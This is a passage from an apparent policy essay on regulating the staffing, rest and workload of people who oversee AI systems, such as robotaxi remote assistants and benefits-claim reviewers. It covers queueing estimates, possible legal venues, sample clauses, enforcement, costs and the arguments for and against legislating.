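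|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 33 seconds | Almost none |
| 1.0 | 72% | 2.5 minutes | Almost none |
| 1.2 | 86% | 6 minutes | 1 second |
| 1.3 | 93% | 14 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1.4 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The formula overstates the longest waits because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't make new requests. But it shows how quickly waits can grow as requests become more frequent. In separate groups, raising the rate from 1.0 to 1.3 requests an hour makes the average wait more than five times as long.

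Pooling almost eliminates the wait, which supports Waymo's choice to pool its assistants, but it doesn't reduce their workload. At 93% utilisation, an assistant has an average of about four seconds between requests, whether or not she works in a pool. A regulator who checked only the company's response time would see a six-second wait and might conclude that it had plenty of staff.

### How staffing rules fail

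A deployer that staffs for the average will be short of people at peaks. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some first sent an assistant a request for confirmation. Waymo later said that the spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delays contributed to congestion. In the invented example, the pool copes well with 1.3 requests an hour but cannot keep up with 1.4, so a modest surge across the whole fleet would overwhelm it.

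File reviewers' workloads also have peaks. If the benefits agency receives 800 claims on Mondays and 425 on each of the other four weekdays, the average is still 500 a day. On Mondays, nine reviewers would have about four minutes for each claim. They could leave some claims until Tuesday, but only if the agency allows it.

Staffing calculations often omit relief cover. If a company with 70 assistants on duty adopted May Mobility's ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, without relief staff, only about 62 would be at their screens at any moment. At 1.2 requests an hour, the average wait in the pool would rise from one second to about 25 seconds, and at 1.3 the assistants could not keep up. Such a company has a strong incentive to discourage breaks. California's nurse regulations require hospitals to maintain the required nurse-to-patient ratio at all times, including during meals and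 breaks, so somebody has to cover for each nurse who leaves the ward.

Quotas can defeat the purpose of a rule on the number of reviewers. The benefits agency might have the required nine reviewers at work but tell each to clear 100 cases a day to reduce a backlog. They would then have 3.6 minutes per case, not much more than the four overworked reviewers had. A manager can cut review time just as much by giving reviewers other tasks, such as answering the telephone. A rule on numbers therefore has to cover quotas and additional duties as well.

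Ratios also go out of date when the AI system changes. Suppose that 400 of the agency's 500 daily claims are easy and take four minutes each, while the other 100 are hard and take 14. The average is six minutes, so nine reviewers are enough, and a legislator might write this into law as one reviewer for every 56 claims. An update then lets the system settle the easy claims by itself. The 100 hard claims still take 23 hours, which is enough work for four reviewers, but the ratio now requires only two, who would have about seven minutes for each claim instead of the 14 they need.

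A ratio can also become too strict. If an update provides better evidence and halves the time a proper check takes, the agency would still have to employ nine people to do the work of five. It would have good reason to ask for an exemption, and inspectors would need a way to judge the request.

### What a workload rule should measure

The law could avoid these problems by requiring deployers to measure whether overseers can do the work properly. EU law already requires labour platforms to provide "sufficient human resources", and American pipeline companies must review their controllers' workload every year. Three measurements would give an AI regulator something more definite to check.

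Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because the system's logs usually contain time stamps. The average can be misleading, since a reviewer might approve 50 files in ten seconds each and leave another open during lunch. A more useful figure is the share of cases that a reviewer decides faster than a careful person could read them. The deployer should determine how long careful review takes by timing rested reviewers who have no quota, separately for easy and hard cases.

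Queue length shows whether there are enough people at the busiest times. The deployer should record the longest waits and the hours when they occur, since a daily average would hide Monday's backlog. It should also record utilisation, because the pool of robotaxi assistants would look comfortably staffed from its queue alone, even at 93% utilisation. A short queue is weak evidence of adequate staffing, because reviewers can keep it short by approving everything.

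Planted errors test the quality of the work directly. If five of the benefits agency's 500 daily cases contained a planted error, reviewers would spend about half an hour a day on those cases in total and see about 105 of them a month. If the team missed 20% of a month's planted errors, its true miss rate would probably lie between about 12% and 28%. This is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but each reviewer would see only about 12 planted errors a month, too few to judge her fairly. The agency should use the results to set caseloads rather than to discipline individuals.

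Deployers can manipulate each of these measurements, but manipulating all three together is harder. Reviewers who rush to shorten the queue will spend less time on each case and probably miss more planted errors. If reviewers leave files open to make their reviews look slower, the queue will grow.

Deployers should also have to act on what they measure, since otherwise they could record a staff shortage for years without fixing it. When the queue passes a set length or detection falls below a set level, the deployer should have to add people or reduce the work. A robotaxi company could keep some vehicles in the depot, and a benefits agency could continue payments until someone has time to review the refusals.

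The best staffing requirement depends on the job. Live monitoring of dangerous systems should require a small fixed minimum number of overseers at all hours, plus a larger number that the deployer justifies by testing its busiest hour and its quietest night. For file reviewers, a minimum time per case and a required detection rate would be more useful than a fixed ratio. Deployers should repeat the tests whenever an update changes which cases reach a person or how long those cases take. Small deployers could instead follow a conservative caseload limit set by the regulator.

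## Placing the duty in law, enforcing it and weighing its cost

A ten-hour limit on night shifts binds a deployer only if it appears in a law, a licence or a contract. The choice among these affects which overseers are protected, how quickly officials can correct a badly set limit, and whether the inspector understands fatigue.

### Six places for the duty

| Place | Whom it binds | How fast it can change | Who inspects |
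|---|---|---|---|
| AI statute | Deployers of high-risk systems, whatever contract their overseers have | The AI Act took over three years to pass, and its 2026 amendment about eight months | National AI authorities |
| Harmonised standard or official guideline | Nobody directly, though providers gain legally by following a standard | Guidelines in months, standards in years | Nobody separately; authorities and auditors use it as a yardstick |
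| Sector rules | Licence holders, such as airlines or robotaxi companies | Usually years | The sector's own inspectors |
| Labour law | Employers | Often five years or more for an EU directive | Labour inspectors |
| Procurement terms | Suppliers that sign the contract | At the next tender or renewal | The buyer |
| Negligence | Anyone who owes others a duty of care | Case by case, after somebody suffers harm | Nobody; courts decide, and insurers may ask questions |

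In the EU, the AI Act is the natural place for a general duty. A sentence added to Article 26 would cover freelance reviewers as well as employees, both in public bodies such as benefits offices and in companies such as banks. But AI authorities have little experience with fatigue, and Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act whenever a numerical requirement in it proved wrong. Legislators could avoid repeated amendments by putting the duty in the Act and letting the European Commission set the numbers in secondary rules.

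A standard could supply some of the detail sooner. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) mention maximum durations for oversight tasks as a possible item on a compliance checklist. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. But a deployer may ignore a standard that covers only the provider's product, so a standard works best as a supplement to a duty on deployers.

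Industry regulators have the best inspectors for enforcing fatigue and staffing requirements, because an aviation or pipeline inspector already knows how to read a roster. The requirements for jobs like remote assistance therefore belong in industry regulators' rules, provided that a general duty covers the jobs no industry regulator handles.

### The EU's labour proposals

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act, which may soon change EU labour law. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management (using software to assign, monitor or evaluate work), health and safety, subcontracting and labour inspections among the Act's subjects. According to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the responsible commissioner hoped at the end of November 2026 that the Commission would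 adopt the proposal in early December. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate it.

The European Parliament has pushed for binding rules. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) describes Parliament's December 2025 call for a directive on AI and algorithmic management at work, which would protect workers' mental health and require human oversight. In October 2026 Parliament voted 413 to 210 for EU rules on psychosocial risks, meaning risks to mental health from how employers organise work. The Commission has three months to respond. *Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) argues that employers should have to assess workload and working time and act on the results.

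Such a duty could help the reviewer with 80 files a day. Her employer would have to assess whether the quota was making her ill, and if software set the quota, the algorithmic-management rules might also cover her. However, like existing labour law, the assessment would protect her health rather than the people whose files she reviews.

A smaller change might do more for an overseer's breaks. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026) lists revising the display screen directive among the options under discussion. The directive requires interruptions in screen work but sets no interval. A revised text could require employers to set an interval for continuous monitoring.

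None of this is likely to happen soon. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries had not published a draft. On the same timetable, member states would have until the end of 2031 to write a Quality Jobs Act proposed in December 2026 into national law, four years after most high-risk AI duties begin to apply.

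### Contracts and lawsuits

A public agency can act much faster when it buys a service. If a city hires a company to review AI-flagged benefit claims, the contract can require six minutes per claim, limit shifts and give the city access to the rosters. The city can withhold payment if the company breaks these terms. But an agency under pressure to save money may award the contract to the bidder with the fewest reviewers. Procurement terms also do not apply when a private bank reviews its own loans.

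Negligence law covers more organisations but usually acts only after someone has suffered harm. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

When a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P should be the reduction in the probability of an accident. Suppose a second night overseer costs €200,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a €10 million accident from 5% to 2%. The expected saving is €300,000 a year, more than the overseer costs, so the deployer is negligent if it leaves one overseer to work alone. If the chance falls only from 3% to 2%, the saving is €100,000, less than the overseer costs, and the deployer is not negligent. No study of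 AI overseers provides these probabilities, so a court would have to guess them.

Htin proposes that deployers should be held negligent if they assign a person to oversee an AI system without designing the work around human cognitive limits, and that following a recognised standard should count as evidence of reasonable care. If a standard covered rest and workload, insurers could also charge deployers less for following it. Without such a standard, a deployer can argue that its 12-hour night shifts are normal in the industry.

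European law gives claimants little specific help. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, explains that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 and has planned no successor. A revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove that a complex product was defective, but it mainly concerns manufacturers. Someone whom a tired overseer failed to protect would usually have to sue the deployer under national negligence law and prove that the roster contributed to the harm. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, expects contracts to settle much of the question until late 2027. Those contracts would not protect someone refused a loan, who is not a party to any agreement about the bank's reviewers.

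### Three sample clauses

The clauses below are illustrations that no legislature has adopted or proposed. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, provides a useful check by distinguishing a policy's promises from the mechanism that carries them out and the evidence that the mechanism worked.

Illustration: a general duty.

> A deployer shall ensure that enough overseers are on duty, and that they are sufficiently rested, to oversee the system effectively whenever it is in use.

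This clause is short and would suit almost any job. It makes a promise but specifies no mechanism or evidence. A deployer with four reviewers for 500 claims could say that four was enough because each claim got a human decision. The deployer could also rename its reviewers "quality assistants" and argue that it had no overseers for the clause to protect.

A drafter could close both gaps by defining an overseer by task rather than job title, and by requiring the deployer to use workload records and tests with planted errors to show that staffing is adequate. The duty would still be hard to enforce against a small deployer with few errors to count, so the regulator would need to publish a safe caseload for small teams.

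Illustration: a fatigue-risk duty with an outer limit.

> A deployer shall identify and reduce fatigue risks among overseers who monitor live systems at night. No night duty period may exceed 10 hours, or 12 hours with tested safeguards. No overseer may be on duty for more than 60 hours in any seven days or on more than four consecutive nights.

The overseer from the opening example could no longer work six 12-hour nights in a row, because the 72 hours would exceed the weekly limit and the fifth night would exceed the limit on consecutive nights.

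A clause limiting an overseer's hours could have several loopholes. The deployer could start her shift at 4 am and call it a day shift, so the law should define a night duty as one that includes any time between, say, 2 am and 5 am. It could have her do the handover before she clocks in, so a duty period should include all the time from when she must report until her release. She could also work 40 hours a week for each of two companies, so the weekly maximum should count hours worked in other jobs.

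"Tested safeguards" is the weakest phrase in the rule, because a deployer could test its three best overseers at the start of a shift and declare that 12 hours is safe. The rule should require tests of ordinary staff late in the shift, and an independent person should choose the errors planted to test them. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, with a written reason for each use and a limit on how often the deployer may use it.

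Illustration: a disclosure duty.

> Every six months, a deployer shall publish the number of overseers on duty, the workload of each and the longest duty periods worked.

A company could comply by reporting averages that hide problems. The benefits agency with nine reviewers would report an average of 56 claims per person per day, even though its Monday queue left only four minutes for each claim. The clause should therefore require figures for the busiest hour, the share of cases decided faster than a careful person could read them, and a breakdown by site and contractor. A common template would let outsiders compare companies.

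Disclosure alone also does not prevent bad rosters. It could still be worth requiring first, because it is cheap and would give legislators the data they lack on caseloads. If a company objects that staffing figures reveal trade secrets, it could give the detailed figures to the regulator and publish ranges.

### Falsified rest records at sea

These clauses all depend on honest records, and merchant shipping shows how unreliable such records can be. Shipping companies can comply with international rules by giving seafarers at least ten hours' rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days, which allows up to 91 hours of work a week. Seafarers record their hours, and inspectors check the records in port.

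A 2020 study by the World Maritime University found that crews routinely adjusted these records. The Nautilus Federation's *Systemic failures in work and rest hours regulations putting lives at risk* (2020) reports that more than 85% of participants who were not seafarers knew about the practice. The journal article *Ship first* (2020) reports that almost all the seafarers studied had adjusted records, mainly because they feared what would happen if an inspector found a violation. They also worried about losing their jobs.

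These figures come from people who took part in research on the subject, so they don't measure what share of all ships keep false records, though they do show that the practice was no secret. Lloyd's List's *‘Systemic failures’ of safe manning rules drive seafarers to falsify work* reports that inspectors rarely checked whether records were accurate and that chronic undermanning led to the false entries. A crew too small to do the work within the limits on hours can either leave some of it undone or exceed the limits and falsify the records.

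Accurate records would not have fully solved the problem. In Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care*, Helen Sampson, who directs the university's research centre on seafarers, says crews can lack rest even when employers follow the rules. She calls fatigue an intractable problem despite better monitoring of hours, and cites the recent case of the *NCL Salten*, which ran aground beside a house in Trondheim after the officer on watch fell asleep. The ship had called at three ports in the previous 24 hours.

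An AI deployer could reproduce these conditions by limiting hours, hiring too few people to meet the limit and asking overseers to fill in their own timesheets. Inspectors should therefore compare the timesheets with login times, building access and the system's decision logs. They should also check whether the payroll had enough people to cover the roster. For example, if one desk ran around the clock for a year with three employees, some of the records are almost certainly false.

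### Electronic logs in American trucks

Automatic records are harder to falsify, and US trucking has tested them on a large scale. In December 2017 regulators began requiring most long-distance truckers to replace paper logs with devices connected to the engine. Stricter enforcement started the following April. The regulator had predicted that the devices would save 26 lives a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) compared small trucking companies, which mostly had to install electronic logging devices, with large ones that mostly had them already. Compliance with the hours rules improved, especially at the small companies. But crashes did not clearly fall, and inspectors cited drivers at small companies more often for speeding and other unsafe driving.

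A likely explanation is that many truckers are paid by the mile. Once they could no longer hide extra hours, they drove faster to cover the same distance. Fatal crashes are rare and have many causes, so the study could have missed a small safety benefit. The findings still give legislators good reason to doubt that better records alone will make anyone safer.

Similarly, if the deployer's software logs a file reviewer out after eight hours but she must still clear 80 files a day, she will spend less time on each. An inspector would still find that the deployer had complied with the hours limit. Whenever the regulator enforces such a limit, it should therefore also check how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch. It should treat a quota that makes careful review impossible as a breach.

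### Making the duty enforceable

Deployers should store records of each overseer's duty periods, breaks and caseload with the system's logs, and keep them for at least as long. Overseers also need a right to copies of their own records. Uber and Ola drivers used EU data protection law to obtain such information in 2023. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a proposed change to that law (separate from the AI amendment already in force) that could let employers refuse requests meant to gather evidence for an employment dispute. Writing the right to copies into the oversight law would avoid this problem.

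Overseers who report fatigue need separate legal protection. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors. But an overseer who says she nearly fell asleep on a lawful roster has not reported a breach. The law should forbid deployers from punishing her for the report or using it to judge her performance. It could make an exception for deliberately false reports.

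People who oversee AI systems also need a right to stop work when they are too tired to do it safely. US airlines may not let a pilot continue a duty period once the pilot reports being too tired to do so safely. EU safety law protects workers who leave their posts in serious and imminent danger, but a tired loan reviewer is not in danger herself. A specific right would fill this gap if it came with pay for the rest of the shift, since few people will report that they are tired if it means losing half a night's wages. The deployer must also have someone ready to take over or a way to stop the system safely. Because sleep-deprived people judge their own condition badly, this right can only supplement limits on hours.

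Langer and colleagues suggest that audits combine cheap checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. An authority could first compare rosters with logs, then order a test with planted errors if the records did not match or review times looked impossibly short. This would spare deployers with no sign of trouble the cost of experiments.

Some employers may prefer to monitor fatigue with a camera. Langer and colleagues point out that the AI Act restricts systems that infer emotions but allows those that infer physical states such as fatigue, and that the two can be hard to separate when tiredness is a symptom of depression. A regulator should not require cameras while it can learn most of what it needs from rosters and planted errors.

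Deployers that breach Article 26 already face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. But each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits agency might pay nothing. For public bodies, an order to suspend automated refusals until enough reviewers are on duty would probably work better than a fine.

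Regulators should be patient with small firms at first. Under the proposed rules on psychosocial risks, Williams Jimenez recommends giving small firms simpler tools, and advice before sanctions, without exempting them. Regulators should give a water company that misunderstands a break rule a chance to correct its mistake, unless it has falsified its rosters.

### Contractors and overseers abroad

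A deployer can hire another company to do the oversight, but the deployer should remain responsible for the overseers' hours and workload. Otherwise the bank in Frankfurt could pass its duty to a contractor overseas, which could pass it to a second contractor with no assets.

According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the European Trade Union Confederation wants the Quality Jobs Act to limit subcontracting chains to two levels and introduce joint and several liability. A claimant could then recover the full amount from either the deployer or the contractor. Legislators could apply the same principle to fines for understaffed oversight.

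German inspectors cannot freely inspect an office in Manila, but they can require the bank to produce the Manila rosters and decision logs, and treat missing records as the bank's own violation. The bank would then have to secure access to those records in its contract. It should also report where its overseers work. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* describes a comparable duty for platform companies, which must already declare work in the country where people carry it out.

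The duty should count night hours by the overseer's local time. Overseers abroad may be covering Europe's night during their own afternoon, and the law should not penalise deployers simply for using them.

### What one more post costs

The calculation below assumes that each employee works 1,700 productive hours a year and costs €60,000, including employer taxes and pension contributions. It adds 15% for night and weekend pay, averaged over the whole week. These figures are round assumptions, not wage statistics, and they exclude recruitment, equipment and office space.

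One extra post around the clock takes about 5.2 people:

5.2 × €60,000 × 1.15 = about €359,000 a year

| Assumption changed | Cost of one added post per year |
|---|---|
| None | €359,000 |
| Each employee costs €40,000 | €239,000 |
| Each employee costs €90,000 | €538,000 |
| Three overlapping ten-hour shifts, so 6.4 people | €442,000 |
| Second person only for 12 hours each night, so 2.6 people, with 25% extra pay | €195,000 |

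A robotaxi company with 3,000 vehicles could easily afford one added post, at about €120 per vehicle a year. The same post would double the cost of staffing a water company's only control desk. A rule that bans lone work should therefore let a small deployer share a relief overseer with a neighbouring company, if the overseer knows both systems and can take over in time.

File review is cheaper to improve. With the same basic wage and no night work, nine reviewers for 500 claims a day cost about €5.10 per claim, compared with €2.30 for four, so the agency would pay about €1,400 more a day. If the extra time prevented two wrongful refusals a day, each would cost about €700 to prevent. Whether that is good value depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, which the agency could measure.

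A penalty must be large enough to outweigh what a deployer saves by understaffing. Suppose a deployer saves €359,000 a year by leaving a required post empty and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. On average, it would still gain by breaking the law if the fine were below about €1.8 million. Small fines would deter it only if inspections were much more frequent.

### The case against legislating

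Ben Green's critique is the most fundamental because he doubts human oversight itself, the safeguard that a fatigue rule would support. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people often cannot do the oversight that policies assign to them. He concludes that such policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). A rule on rest could make this worse, because a government that had bought a bad fraud detector could defend it by telling the public that well-rested professionals check every case.

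This could easily happen if legislators adopted the rule alone. Some tasks are beyond even a rested person. Htin gives the example of a doctor who must verify a tumour that an AI system found from patterns no human can see.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they rely on it. A fatigue law could include a version of this by requiring the deployer to test first whether rested overseers with enough time catch planted errors. If they don't, the deployer could not count their review as a safeguard and would have to change the system or stop using it for that decision. Rest and staffing rules would apply only to oversight that passed the test. This answers most of Green's objection, but legislators might drop the test because it is the expensive part, and his objection would then hold.

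Deployers also have an incentive to avoid the cost by removing people. Article 26 prevents this for high-risk systems, but a company might try to keep its system out of that category. The AI Act exempts some systems on its list of sensitive uses if they do not materially influence decisions, so a bank might describe its credit model as only preparing a file for a human. Bauer notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a system stays high-risk if the person involved cannot in fact overturn its output.

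Outside the high-risk category, a costly duty could lead a company to drop voluntary human checks. Sometimes that would be harmless because the checks did nothing, but to avoid discouraging useful ones, legislators should limit the staffing duty to oversight that the law requires or that a company cites as a safeguard. For example, a small firm that has an employee glance at its AI-written advertisements shouldn't need a fatigue plan.

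Other critics would spend the money on design. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his own research came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. A better interface might help both rested and tired reviewers for as long as the product is in use. Wilson and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to reduce performance. On this view, a second automated check could be cheaper and more accurate than a second reviewer.

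The critics have a good case when it comes to coding agents, where a sandbox prevents harm from actions that tired users would approve. Their case is weaker for live monitoring at night, because no interface removes the effect of the body clock. Average accuracy is also not enough to judge oversight when a person needs to hear a claimant's explanation or notice that the system has misinterpreted a new situation. The law could let deployers choose the cheaper remedy by reducing the required staffing when tests show that a redesign or automated check catches as many errors. It should still require someone to be awake if the safety case depends on a human response.

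The remaining objection is that the rules would come too early. A robotaxi assistant's job may look quite different in three years, and a statute that fixes today's ratio of vehicles to assistants could lock companies into a bad arrangement. This is a strong reason to keep ratios and caseloads out of the statute and to give them an expiry date. The objection is weaker for limits on night work, because assistants' need for sleep will not change. For daytime reviewers, whose fatigue nobody has measured well, legislators could reasonably start with disclosure and breaks and wait for evidence before setting shift limits.

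### The case for legislating

Without a staffing rule, a company that adds a relief overseer around the clock pays about €359,000 a year more than a competitor that runs a similar control room without one. Customers cannot see the difference, and a serious error may not happen for years, so the company will be under pressure to cut the post. A common legal minimum removes much of this pressure because competitors have to pay for the post too.

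Some companies give staff reasonable schedules despite competition. May Mobility gives its assistants regular breaks and keeps them off night shifts, though no law requires it. But it doesn't run a night service, so its policy is little evidence of what it would do if a rival offered one at a lower price. Employers may also find that rested staff stay longer and make fewer expensive mistakes. A law adds less when the employer bears the harm from errors, and matters most when that harm falls on a benefit claimant or a pedestrian.

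The second argument is about who takes the blame. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night. The car's automated system had failed to classify Herzberg correctly, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Htin calls someone in the driver's position a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failures.

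The driver helped cause the crash by being distracted, not through lack of sleep. But US investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching automation that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A staffing rule would have made that decision a matter for the regulator before anyone died, and would later have given the court a clear standard for judging the company as well as the driver.

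Spatola warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", where a person is in the workflow but cannot scrutinise anything. Current law makes this easy, because a deployer can point to an assigned reviewer, a training certificate and a stop button. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for making a system look safe through such claims.

Staffing records make it easier to test the benefits agency's claim that a trained person reviews every refusal. They might show that four reviewers handled 500 claims, with 2.9 minutes for each check when a check takes six. A claimant who had lost her income could use those figures in an appeal, and the agency would have to explain how a reviewer had time to read her file.
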